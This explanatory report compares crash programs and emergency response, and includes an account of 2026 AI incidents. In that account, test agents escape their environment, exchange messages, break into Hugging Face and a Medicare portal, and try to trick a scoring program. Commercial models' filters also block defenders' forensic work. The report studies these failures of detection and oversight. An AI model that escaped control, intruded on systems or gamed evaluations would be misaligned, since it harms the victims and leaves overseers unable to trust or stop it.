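The share of flaws that were patched doubled while the backlog tripled. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in 164 days. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. A flaw counts as "patched" once its maintainers release a fix, so many users may still be running the old version.

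The backlog may be smaller than it looks, because some reports are wrong and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. But many suspected flaws have yet to reach maintainers. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 by November, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in May that verifying, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

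Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck doubts the totals. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he found that Anthropic's models rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. In November he counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, about a third of the number on its dashboard (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, checked 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic had sent him. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low-severity ones. False reports take time that volunteer maintainers could spend on real flaws.

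Companies repair their own code much faster. Businesses used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is partly because a company can change its own software without persuading a volunteer. According to Hackaday, Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes in October 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month the year before. Its customers still had to test and install them.

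In the August 2025 final of a contest organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them. That October, Google said its CodeMender system had contributed 72 security fixes to free software in six months. Such systems could shorten the wait for a patch, but someone has to check the patches they write. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. Customers under attack may welcome the option, but a hospital may prefer to wait for the review.

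Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, so keeping a flaw secret while maintainers work on it has become less safe. Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed twelve days after Google did. Hackaday reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely, plans to release fixes more often because, in several cases, AI found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently. Releasing a fix also shows attackers where to look. Google has found at least one criminal operation in which AI agents turn new patches into attacks without human help, according to Help Net Security.

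CISA has responded by shortening its deadlines. When attackers began using an OpenSSH flaw in November 2026, it gave federal agencies three days to patch. An order like that can speed up installation, but it can't make a volunteer write a patch sooner. To help with writing patches, the Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended money and expert staff for the people who maintain critical free software. That help would leave the maintainers in charge of the repair.

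## What made the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed fast?

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and Operation Warp Speed helped companies develop Covid-19 vaccines and bought the doses. Both US crash programs were public-private hybrids, organized like the Cyber Safety Review Board but with tighter control. The government set the goal and paid, while several private firms or laboratories did the work in parallel.

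### The slow years before 1942

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The response was slow, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Energy Department's official history. Roosevelt first discussed the letter on October 11, then set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee's first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000.

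The delay came mainly from uncertainty about whether a bomb would be ready in time to matter, not from indecision at the top. In June 1940, Roosevelt took less than ten minutes to approve a new research committee proposed by the science administrator Vannevar Bush. But in two reviews in the spring and summer of 1941, experts promised nothing useful soon.

Bush got a better answer that July from Britain, where a government panel called the MAUD Committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, which could be built in about two years. Britain had sent earlier reports to Briggs. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in August to ask why nobody had replied, he found that Briggs had locked the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee.

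Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941, and received Roosevelt's written approval on January 19, 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor. Even then the Army moved cautiously. That summer the colonel in charge put off buying an excellent site in Tennessee to study it further.

General Leslie Groves took command on September 17, 1942, and acted to buy the site within two days. The first bomb test followed on July 16, 1945, 34 months after he took command. The government had taken longer, 37 months, to get from Einstein's letter to Groves's appointment.

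### One commander and five methods

Wartime factories competed for steel, copper and machine tools, and the War Production Board decided whose orders came first. According to an account published by Y-12, a Tennessee complex that began as one of his plants, Groves himself wrote the letter giving the project the highest rating, AAA. He told the board's head, Donald Nelson, that he would go to the president if Nelson didn't sign it.

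Groves used the AAA priority rating sparingly. According to the Manhattan District's *Priorities Program*, part of the project's own wartime history, officials kept the project's overall rating level with that of other war construction to avoid attracting attention, and gave AAA only to orders that justified it. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the project's magnets.

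Private companies did most of the building. DuPont took on the plutonium plants for its costs plus one dollar, because it still resented accusations of profiteering in the First World War. Tennessee Eastman, Union Carbide, Westinghouse and General Electric built or ran other parts. By the end of the war Groves had spent about $2.2 billion.

The hardest task was to make enough bomb material. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and it is hard to separate because its atoms are almost identical to the rest. The alternative was to make plutonium in a reactor. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders could not tell which of four methods would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. The Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the project, kept working on a fifth.

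| Method | Early judgment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Many scientists' first choice | Groves's committee canceled it in November 1942 after parts kept failing |
| Gaseous diffusion | The only method the British panel recommended | Worked by early 1945, at lower purity than planned |
| Electromagnetic separation | In the lead by late 1942 | First four units ran together in April 1944, four months late |
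| Plutonium from reactors | DuPont thought mass production by 1945 unlikely | First plutonium from the main plant reached the bomb laboratory in February 1945 |
| Thermal diffusion (Navy) | Project leaders passed over it in 1940 and 1942 | Fed slightly enriched uranium to the other plants in 1945 |

None of the uranium separation methods that experts favored would have been enough alone. In 1942 the scientific committee considered relying entirely on the electromagnetic method, but two years later the electromagnetic plant was producing too little. Engineers in Tennessee finally got enough uranium by combining three methods.

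One of the three uranium enrichment methods, thermal diffusion, came from outside Groves's command. Groves did not know how far Philip Abelson had got with it at the Navy until Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, wrote to him in April 1944. Groves then gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's. If Roosevelt had put all uranium research under one command in 1942, its leaders would probably have shut down Abelson's work, since they had already judged it too slow.

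A contractor's independent judgment saved the plutonium plant. In September 1944 the first big reactor, at Hanford, Washington, lost power within hours of starting up and stopped the next day. Xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. The contractor, DuPont, had installed many more fuel tubes than the design needed, although some scientists had complained that the company was too cautious. Filling the extra tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon.

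Haste also caused setbacks. Groves skipped the small trial plants that manufacturers normally build first, and in December 1943 he had to shut down the first electromagnetic unit and send its magnet coils back to the factory. Even under a single command, Groves was not told everything. The physicist Arthur Compton had the world's first reactor built under the stands of a Chicago stadium without telling Groves or the scientific committee beforehand. When they found out, they spent several days checking before they were satisfied that the reactor would not run out of control in the middle of a city.

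### Paying for vaccines before anyone knew they worked

Operation Warp Speed started with much better science. Researchers had spent decades working on messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which give cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. Moderna began testing one on volunteers in March 2020, two months after a Shanghai laboratory published the COVID-19 virus's genome. The government announced the program on May 15 as a partnership between the Defense and Health departments. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021.

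Vaccine makers normally finish each stage of testing before paying for the next, since most candidates fail and the later trials are the expensive ones. Under Warp Speed, companies overlapped the trials and began large-scale manufacturing while they were still running, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programs for Congress.)

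A made-up example shows why a company would not build a vaccine production line by itself before knowing whether the vaccine works. Suppose the line costs $1 billion, the vaccine has a 40% chance of working, and building early would save six months. Building early wastes $600 million on average, so it is worth doing if having a working vaccine six months sooner is worth more than $1.5 billion. It is worth far more than that to a country in a pandemic, but the company would collect only a small part of the benefit.

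The government therefore took on much of the risk. From March to November 2020 it signed awards worth about $12.8 billion for developing, making or buying an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). By mid-March 2021 it had committed at least $20 billion in total. It backed six vaccines, two of each of three types, so that a flaw in one type could not end the program.

Suppose each of Operation Warp Speed's six vaccines had a 40% chance of success. If the chances were independent, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. If the two vaccines of each type always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 78%. If all six had been of one type and always succeeded or failed together, it would be 40%, the same as for a single vaccine.

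Five companies took development money from Warp Speed and let officials into their factories. Pfizer, which worked with the German firm BioNTech, took no development money and accepted only a guaranteed purchase of 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, so officials knew less about its production. Officials helped other manufacturers by putting priority ratings on supply contracts, as Groves had done, and by getting visas for foreign engineers.

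The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not Warp Speed, decided whether a vaccine was safe. It wanted about two months of follow-up on at least half the volunteers before it would authorize one. The White House held up that guidance because it made authorization before the November election unlikely, but the FDA published it anyway on October 6. The agency was not fully independent, since it belongs to the Health Department, but its outside advisers met in public, and nine vaccine makers had promised in September not to seek authorization without adequate evidence.

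The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 11, 2020, three weeks after the company applied, and Moderna's a week later. Both were about 95% effective in trials. Pfizer's authorization came 335 days after scientists published the virus's genome and 210 days after the government announced Operation Warp Speed.

Vaccinating people went less well. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about 2.8 million had received a dose by then. By January 31, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the program's goal of 300 million. Health officials and hospitals told GAO that states often did not know how many doses they would receive or when. In September, GAO had urged the Health Department to set a date for sharing a national distribution plan.

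Operation Warp Speed had paid for factories and trials, but vaccinations depended on 64 state, territorial and local health programs that had little time to prepare. They improved quickly, and by March 27 providers had given 148 million of the 181 million doses delivered.

### Three buyers of the same vaccines

Britain and the European Union bought many of the same vaccines as the United States, so differences in science explain little of the gap between them and the United States. Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 under Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor who reported to the prime minister. By the end of the year it had secured access to 357 million doses from seven developers. The EU launched its buying strategy in June, later than Britain and the United States, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022).

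| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the joint effort (2020) | May | April | June |
| First authorization (2020) | December 11 | December 2 | December 21 |
| Priority access in early contracts | Yes | Yes | No |
| People with a first dose by late March 2021 | About 28% | About 45% | About 11% |

The EU had the money to sign contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses by the end of 2021, but it spent later than the United States and negotiated weaker terms. The European Court of Auditors found that none of the EU's eight advance purchase agreements gave it priority access to doses, and that the Commission did not fully analyze the difficulties of production until it had signed most of the agreements. When deliveries fell short in early 2021, the EU had little leverage over the manufacturers.

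The EU started late partly because so many governments were involved. In June 2020 France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands announced a deal with AstraZeneca for up to 400 million doses. The European Commission then took over the negotiations for all 27 member states and signed in late August. Purchasing was centralized, but the Commission did not have sole authority over it, because a committee with a representative from every member state supervised it. This arrangement protected small countries, which might otherwise have had to bid against large ones.

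The table exaggerates the difference in speed. Britain delayed second doses by up to twelve weeks, which let it give more people a first dose. The EU had exported about 77 million doses by late March, while the United States kept nearly everything it made. The EU caught up with the United States in doses per person by about the end of July. Some of the American and British lead came from getting priority for doses, which speeds up delivery to one country without increasing total production.

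### Which part produced the speed?

Central command does not by itself explain why these projects were fast. Germany was a dictatorship and its chemists had discovered nuclear fission, yet its government never settled on a coherent plan for a bomb. Warp Speed's command also contributed little to inventing Pfizer's vaccine, which was ready a week before Moderna's without the program's development money. The promise of a large sale probably helped, as did a German government grant to BioNTech, but Pfizer ran its own trials.

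Early money mattered most. Groves and Warp Speed both paid for factories before they knew what would work, whereas the EU spent much of its money after other buyers had reserved the first doses. The Manhattan Project has no comparison case, so the effect of Groves's leadership is hard to separate from that of the war, which gave him almost unlimited funds. The Tennessee land purchase is the best evidence that his leadership mattered, because the money and the site were already available.

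Running several methods at once also mattered a great deal, because the experts had favored the wrong ones. This is an unusual kind of centralization, in which one person controls the budget so that several teams can ignore one another's opinions about what will work.

The two programs differed most in their outside checks. Warp Speed had a regulator that could refuse its products. The Manhattan Project had review committees, but the main one, in late 1942, consisted of an MIT engineer and three employees of DuPont, which was about to become a major contractor. Gosling writes that secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Secrecy kept Congress and the public from asking questions, though it did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

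### Building a thing and stopping one

Funding six vaccines in parallel speeds up a crash program because only one of them has to work. The same approach doesn't help a government halt six dangerous training runs, because all of them have to stop.

Both programs also began with a known danger and an agreed test of success. The Manhattan Project could test whether a bomb exploded, and Warp Speed could count how many vaccinated people fell ill in trials. An AI authority would often have to start by finding out whether a danger existed. Its position would be closer to Bush's in 1941, when quick access to the president gained him little because the evidence was weak.

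The Manhattan Project is a poor model for how to stop a project. Its leaders started it because they feared a German bomb, but by late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned this. The project kept going at full speed, with Japan as the target. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had helped draft Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and 69 other scientists in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan detailed terms and a chance to surrender. The petition went through the Army and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

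On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women, out of nearly seven million people vaccinated with it, developed a rare, severe type of blood clot. States and pharmacy chains stopped giving the vaccine that day without an order. The pause lasted ten days and ended with a warning label. The halt was quick because doctors had a national system for reporting side effects, and because the people reading the reports did not work for Operation Warp Speed, which had bought the vaccine.

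A hybrid could still help with AI by building what a response needs. July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by AI employees, called for tools to check whether a rival had really slowed down. A government could fund several teams to develop them and promise to buy whichever passed an independent test. It could do the same for software patches, which volunteers can't write fast enough. Such a program would need to start well before an emergency, because Warp Speed took seven months to deliver its first vaccine even though the science was nearly ready.

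### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the military's highest priority rating for their supplies. The plan combined government support with private companies' work, and it would have sped up the AI development that an emergency authority might have to stop.

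In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke China, which might sabotage it. Such a project would be hard to hide because satellites can see modern data centers, whereas Leslie Groves, who ran the original project, could hide his factories in remote valleys.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* puts more weight on control. Nine founding countries, led by the United States, would ban large training runs outside a joint project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The main benefit would be that, with no close rival, the project could pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion.

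Its voting rules would make some decisions quick and others slow. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Releasing a model would require two thirds of the votes. The other eight founders would hold a combined 15%, so all nine would have 67%, barely enough. Unless other members supported a release, any founder with more than a tiny share of the votes could block it.

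The leaders of all nine would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centers. If each could use them alone, halts would be easy and releases hard. But if each leader had the 10% chance of a false alarm from the earlier made-up example, at least one would wrongly stop the project 61% of the time. The proposal's author favors the idea only tentatively, and his main worries include bureaucracy and bad decision-making.

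In an earlier analysis, Forethought also expected a single Western project to be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. The Manhattan Project can't show whether merging companies slows them down, because there was almost no American bomb program to merge before it. The closest parallel is Los Alamos, which in 1943 brought together weapons research from universities across the country. Oppenheimer expected a single laboratory to be faster and more accurate, and insisted that its scientists be free to discuss their work with each other.

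Los Alamos also worked on more than one bomb design at a time. Its first plan for plutonium was to fire one piece into another, as in a gun. In July 1944 measurements showed that this would not work, and Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, which squeezes the plutonium from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer had already been studying implosion there for a year as a low priority. A merged AI project could protect minority approaches in the same way, but only if its director chose to, whereas separate companies pursue different methods without anyone's permission.

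Some people who favor a merger would be glad if it slowed AI down. They see bureaucracy as a benefit while the project is building more capable models, but the same bureaucracy would have to act quickly if one of those models turned out to be dangerous.

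## Who noticed and contained the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack computers. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was not supposed to have open internet access. Hundreds of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face ended the attack without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI took another week to find out that they were its own.

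### The attack on Hugging Face

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. The rest come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes a longer account by Hugging Face.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
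| June 27 | A security tool alerts OpenAI, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI's staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 9 | The agents' first action against Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
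| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert reaches OpenAI, whose staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | The two companies work out that OpenAI's agents were the attackers |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents did most of the damage over a weekend. Hugging Face could respond without anyone's permission, and it stopped them on the Monday, four and a half days after their first action. It replaced the stolen login credentials and published its account three days later, while still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

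Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions with other companies' commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's models. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, and finished in hours a job it thought would usually take days. Because the weights were open, Hugging Face could run the model on its own computers without waiting for a developer to lift a filter.

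Cutting off the agents protected only Hugging Face. OpenAI's tests kept running for six more days, and on July 19 agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. That activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. A central authority that received reports from both companies might have matched the reports sooner, but only if OpenAI had reported what its staff found on July 5. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack when Hugging Face went to law enforcement.

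### Three warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong three times before the attack began, so the delay came after detection. After the July 5 outage, they repaired the system and told its maker about the flaw, but OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how significant the agents' messages to one another were. As with the technician at Ericsson, the people who knew about the problem were not the ones who could act on it.

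Stopping the test on June 27 would have delayed some research, but it might also have prevented an attack that began twelve days later, if OpenAI had used the time to find out what the agents were doing. The smoke detector principle recommends reversible pauses like this, which do little harm if the alarm is false. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The company says the agents' behavior didn't fit the usual categories of safety or security problem, which different teams handle.

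To fix the problem, OpenAI is centralizing its incident response. It is defining triggers that would require staff to escalate a case when, for example, agents coordinate without permission, and it is specifying who may pause a run. This is a point in favor of hierarchy, at least inside a single company whose teams had each seen part of the problem.

OpenAI could not complete the shutdown at once, even with full control of its own computers. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down every use of the family of models behind most of the attack, but it found another version on July 29, ten days after it began stopping the tests. A state agency that ordered the same shutdown would have had to rely on OpenAI's staff to find the copies.

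### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked two independent AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning before they acted. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 that had joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

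The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators, who had mainly the agents' actions to go on, believed the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. A developer that believed the first explanation might have moved the answers somewhere safer and expected the problem to end.

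This correction appeared 44 days after the attack ended, on the same day as OpenAI's own report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, and all three warnings fell outside that period. The evidence on why OpenAI reacted slowly therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

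METR has since asked for outside investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also suggests starting with narrower inquiries, which would give the public the basic facts sooner. That seems sensible, since a full investigation of causes could take months and other developers running similar tests need those facts immediately.

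### The Australian Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack also brought an older incident to light. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read some files that were not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the breach, and that OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

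Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion, which it found while reviewing billions of earlier runs. OpenAI then waited 29 days to tell Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but concedes that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Hugging Face, by contrast, had announced the attack against it before it knew the full extent.

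OpenAI's email reached a public inbox for security tips at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked the inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, on September 15, the agency confirmed that the flaw was real and told the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for cybersecurity. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public the next day in New York.

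The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both heard nine days after the email arrived, though the institute's staff were probably the best qualified people in the government to judge a misbehaving agent. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* describes the news going first to the Signals Directorate, then to the responsible minister, and then to Albanese's office. The delays at each level add up, as in the earlier model of five officials who each wait for the one below.

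In the agency's defense, the intrusion was long over and Albanese later called it minor, so nobody had much reason to hurry. Most of the delay also came before the email, since OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it. If Services Australia had told the prime minister within the hour, he would have learned of the breach after 83 days instead of 92.

### Anthropic, Google and the British tests

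Other developers also had incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure can prompt others to check their records or publish what they already know. Google confirmed an incident from May only after a press report in September.

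The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for this kind of behavior. On September 28 it reported results for an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked simulated targets it had not been told to attack, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The institute found this dangerous behavior without a real victim, but it published the result 25 days after OpenAI had begun releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen the result earlier.

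### How long each stage took

On September 20, an OpenAI agent escaped again, during a training run. California's complaint against OpenAI, cited by IBTimes UK, alleges that the company detected the escape within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI disclosed the escape within five days. With this incident, there are four whose dates can be compared.

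| Incident | Start to first notice | First notice to stop | Start to public disclosure | First to notice | First to tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, May 26 | A few days at most | About 54 days | 71 days | Developer | Developer |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 9 | About 4 days | About a day or less | 7 days | Victim | Victim |
| Medicare portal, June 19 | 54 days | Over before anyone noticed | 97 days | Developer | Government |
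| Training run, September 20 | Minutes | 2 hours | 5 days or less | Developer | Developer |

The developer was usually first to notice because only it could see the agents' activity from the start. It was slow when its staff noticed something but did not recognize it as serious. OpenAI was far quicker in the September case, probably because it had improved its monitoring and everyone there now knew what an escape looked like. Victims varied just as much. Hugging Face caught the attack in days, while Services Australia learned of its intrusion from the intruder's owner.

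Outside evaluators and the press played a smaller part in noticing the incidents. METR and Redwood arrived after the attack was over and helped with correction. A press report prompted Google to confirm its incident, but about four months had passed by then.

The table cannot include undetected incidents, so it makes everyone's detection record look better than it is. If 100 intrusions happened and developers noticed 40 of them after ten days on average, while nobody ever noticed the other 60, the public record would show an average detection time of ten days.

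Companies also keep some known incidents private. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but had told the state's investigators of more than 80. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and the state has not proved its claims. If the figures are right, the public had heard of at most about a third of the cases. All four rows in the table come from OpenAI, which is better evidence of what the company has published, or has had to publish, than of whether it responds more slowly than its rivals.

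The largest gap is that no central AI authority existed in 2026 to compare these times with. Inspectors stationed inside OpenAI might have insisted on stopping the test on June 27, or might equally have accepted the on-call staff's judgment, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for a busy superior who knows less than her subordinates.

### Inquiries and lawsuits

American state governments responded to the Hugging Face attack separately and in parallel. On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's admission, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to the company to demand more openness (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). In the letter, they faulted OpenAI for never confirming that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

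IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California issued its own subpoena in October. The state sued on November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's admission. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large, and of misleading people about its safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the case.

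The fines alone would hardly worry OpenAI. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant and has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, though a different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more, but it would come long after the attack it was meant to address. The lawsuit belongs to the correction stage, and it has already been useful because the public learned of the 80 cases from it.

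Australia's national government took a more centralized route. On November 10, about seven weeks after announcing a review by several agencies, Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator with significant penalties, and the government hopes to introduce legislation in 2027. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). On November 23, a minister released almost 100 pages of correspondence that Senator Fatima Payman had requested, which gave more detail about how the government had handled the news.

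HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police opened no investigation in the meantime because nobody had formally reported a crime. The proposed rules would require developers to report harm caused by AI within a fixed time, and companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties. That protection would reduce the motive to hide bad news, which a regulator's large fines would otherwise strengthen.

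The government has not said how long developers would have to report. If the limit were three days from discovery, Australia would have learned of the Medicare intrusion 26 days sooner, but the limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed.

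## Who can stop a frontier training run or deployment soonest?

A prompt incident report helps only if it reaches someone who can switch the model off. The table lists eight kinds of actor in order of how close they are to the machines, starting with the people who run them. Several of the times come from non-AI emergencies, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly each actor could respond.

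| Actor | What it can switch off | Legal right | Shortest documented time | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | The company's own training runs, tests and hosted models | Ownership | About 2 hours after an alarm (OpenAI, September 2026, as California alleges) | Rivals' models, stolen weights |
| Cloud or data-center operator | A customer's computers | Contract | Just over a day from notice (Amazon and Parler, 2021) | Developers with their own data centers |
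| Electricity supplier | Grid power to a site | Safety, billing and emergency rules | Minutes, in grid emergencies | Sites with their own generators |
| Chip maker | Future deliveries | Freedom to refuse a sale | No known remote shutdown | Chips already installed |
| US government | Foreigners' access to a model | Export controls | The same evening (Anthropic, June 2026) | Use of the model by Americans |
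| US state | Activities that need a state permit | Permits, lawsuits | 22 days (Cruise robotaxis, 2023) | AI models, which need no permit |
| European Union | A model's availability in Europe | AI Act, privacy law | About a day (ChatGPT in Italy, 2023) | Research before a model's release |
| Courts | Whatever the parties control | Injunctions | About a day (X in Brazil, 2024) | Anyone they have no power over |

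None of them can recall open weights.

### The people nearest the machines

A developer's staff can stop a training run without anyone else's consent, and little work is lost because training programs regularly save their progress in checkpoints. If a run saves a checkpoint every hour, an abrupt stop loses half an hour of work on average. But staff can misjudge whether to stop, as when OpenAI's on-call engineers saw an alert on June 27 and let the test continue.

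A cloud company can cut off a customer that breaks its contract. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would stop hosting the site the next night because Parler had failed to remove violent threats. Parler went offline and sued, and ten days later a federal judge refused to make Amazon restore it. Cloud companies have less reason to cut off a leading AI developer, because Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also run their own data centers, so no separate operator could cut them off there.

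Electricity suppliers can cut power within minutes when the grid is about to fail, as Texas utilities did to millions of homes in February 2021. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users, such as data centers, to be ready for such cuts. But these rules protect the grid and give suppliers no right to judge what a customer's computers are doing. Cutting the power also might not stop the computers, because data centers can switch to backup supplies. About 60 did so almost at once after a power line fault in northern Virginia in July 2024, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

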